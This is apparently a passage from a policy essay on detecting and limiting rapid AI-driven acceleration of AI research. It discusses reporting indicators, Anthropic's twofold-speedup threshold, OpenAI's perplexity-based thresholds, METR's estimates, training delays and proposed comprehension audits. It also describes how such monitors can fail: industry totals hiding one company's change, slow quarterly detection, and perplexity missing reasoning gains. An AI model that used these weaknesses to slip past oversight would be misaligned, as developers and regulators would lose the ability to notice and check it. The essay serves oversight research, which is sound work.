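| Can people still supervise the work? | how the company decides to expand internal use of AI; AI's role in major research decisions; how staff oversee it; any incidents |

The efficiency figures would be especially valuable because uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for much of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. But Chan and colleagues set no alarm levels for any of the figures, and they leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

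Some of the data are commercially sensitive. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies but could hide the change a monitor needs to find. If one of five equally sized companies doubled its pace, the industry average would rise by only 20 per cent.

Infrequent reporting also delays detection. With quarterly reports, a change would be about six weeks old on average before it could appear in any report, and a detector would usually need several reports to confirm it.

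### Whether any indicator value triggers a limit

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) conclude in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published figures on AI's role in its research would trigger limits. This seems correct for the figures the paper discusses, such as the 26 per cent of Anthropic's development work that AI led in August. But Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold for a related quantity, a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI.

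Anthropic has since announced that it has met that threshold. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

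Meeting the threshold does not appear to oblige Anthropic to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the current policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

Both companies announced further measures or proposals on 30 November. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

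Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has also begun a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. Such a wait lengthens the feedback loop whether or not an alarm goes off. If each loop takes 90 days and multiplies capability by a fixed factor, a 14-day wait reduces the growth rate by 13 per cent, and a 90-day wait halves it. The effect would be smaller if researchers could keep using the previous model to improve later ones during the wait.

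*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal, which is closer to a trigger, for industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Crossing the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token.

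Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it depends on how the software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. Dividing the loss by the number of characters in an agreed text would remove this difference.

More seriously, perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If reasoning models caused the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024, a perplexity threshold might have missed much of it. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published and that the proposal leaves enforcement unresolved.

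As reported, none of these measures includes an indicator value that would automatically stop work. Bodkin and colleagues' conclusion therefore still seems to hold, except that Anthropic's twofold threshold is numerical, though it apparently has no automatic limit attached.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold is useful because a company can't easily raise it once the results become inconvenient. But the threshold alone isn't enough, as Anthropic's experience shows. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

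The result also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A usable threshold therefore has to specify the data, start date and calculation in advance.

An alarm rule also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's estimate, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, would have triggered a rule that required only that the interval include 2, but not one that required the central estimate to reach 2 or the whole interval to be above 2. The first rule suits a minor response such as an outside review, whereas a long pause needs stronger evidence.

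Judgement can use evidence that no formula includes, but it can be slow. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has admitted it did not always recognise significant acceleration promptly and may fail to again. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came at least 118 days later.

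An outside judgement also takes time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute. Evaluators who already work inside a company could at least start sooner.

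It is probably best to let fixed thresholds trigger minor responses automatically and to have people decide on major ones by a deadline. For example, an estimate whose interval includes 2 could trigger an outside review, and the company would have to wait for the reviewers' report before starting its next large training run. This would prevent the company from putting off a response indefinitely by calling the evidence uncertain.

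Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't require measuring acceleration. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release its work. If staff didn't understand 10 per cent of the research, 22 random audits would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one piece they didn't understand. The audits could reveal a loss of human oversight even if progress were slow, but they would miss an acceleration that the staff understood well.
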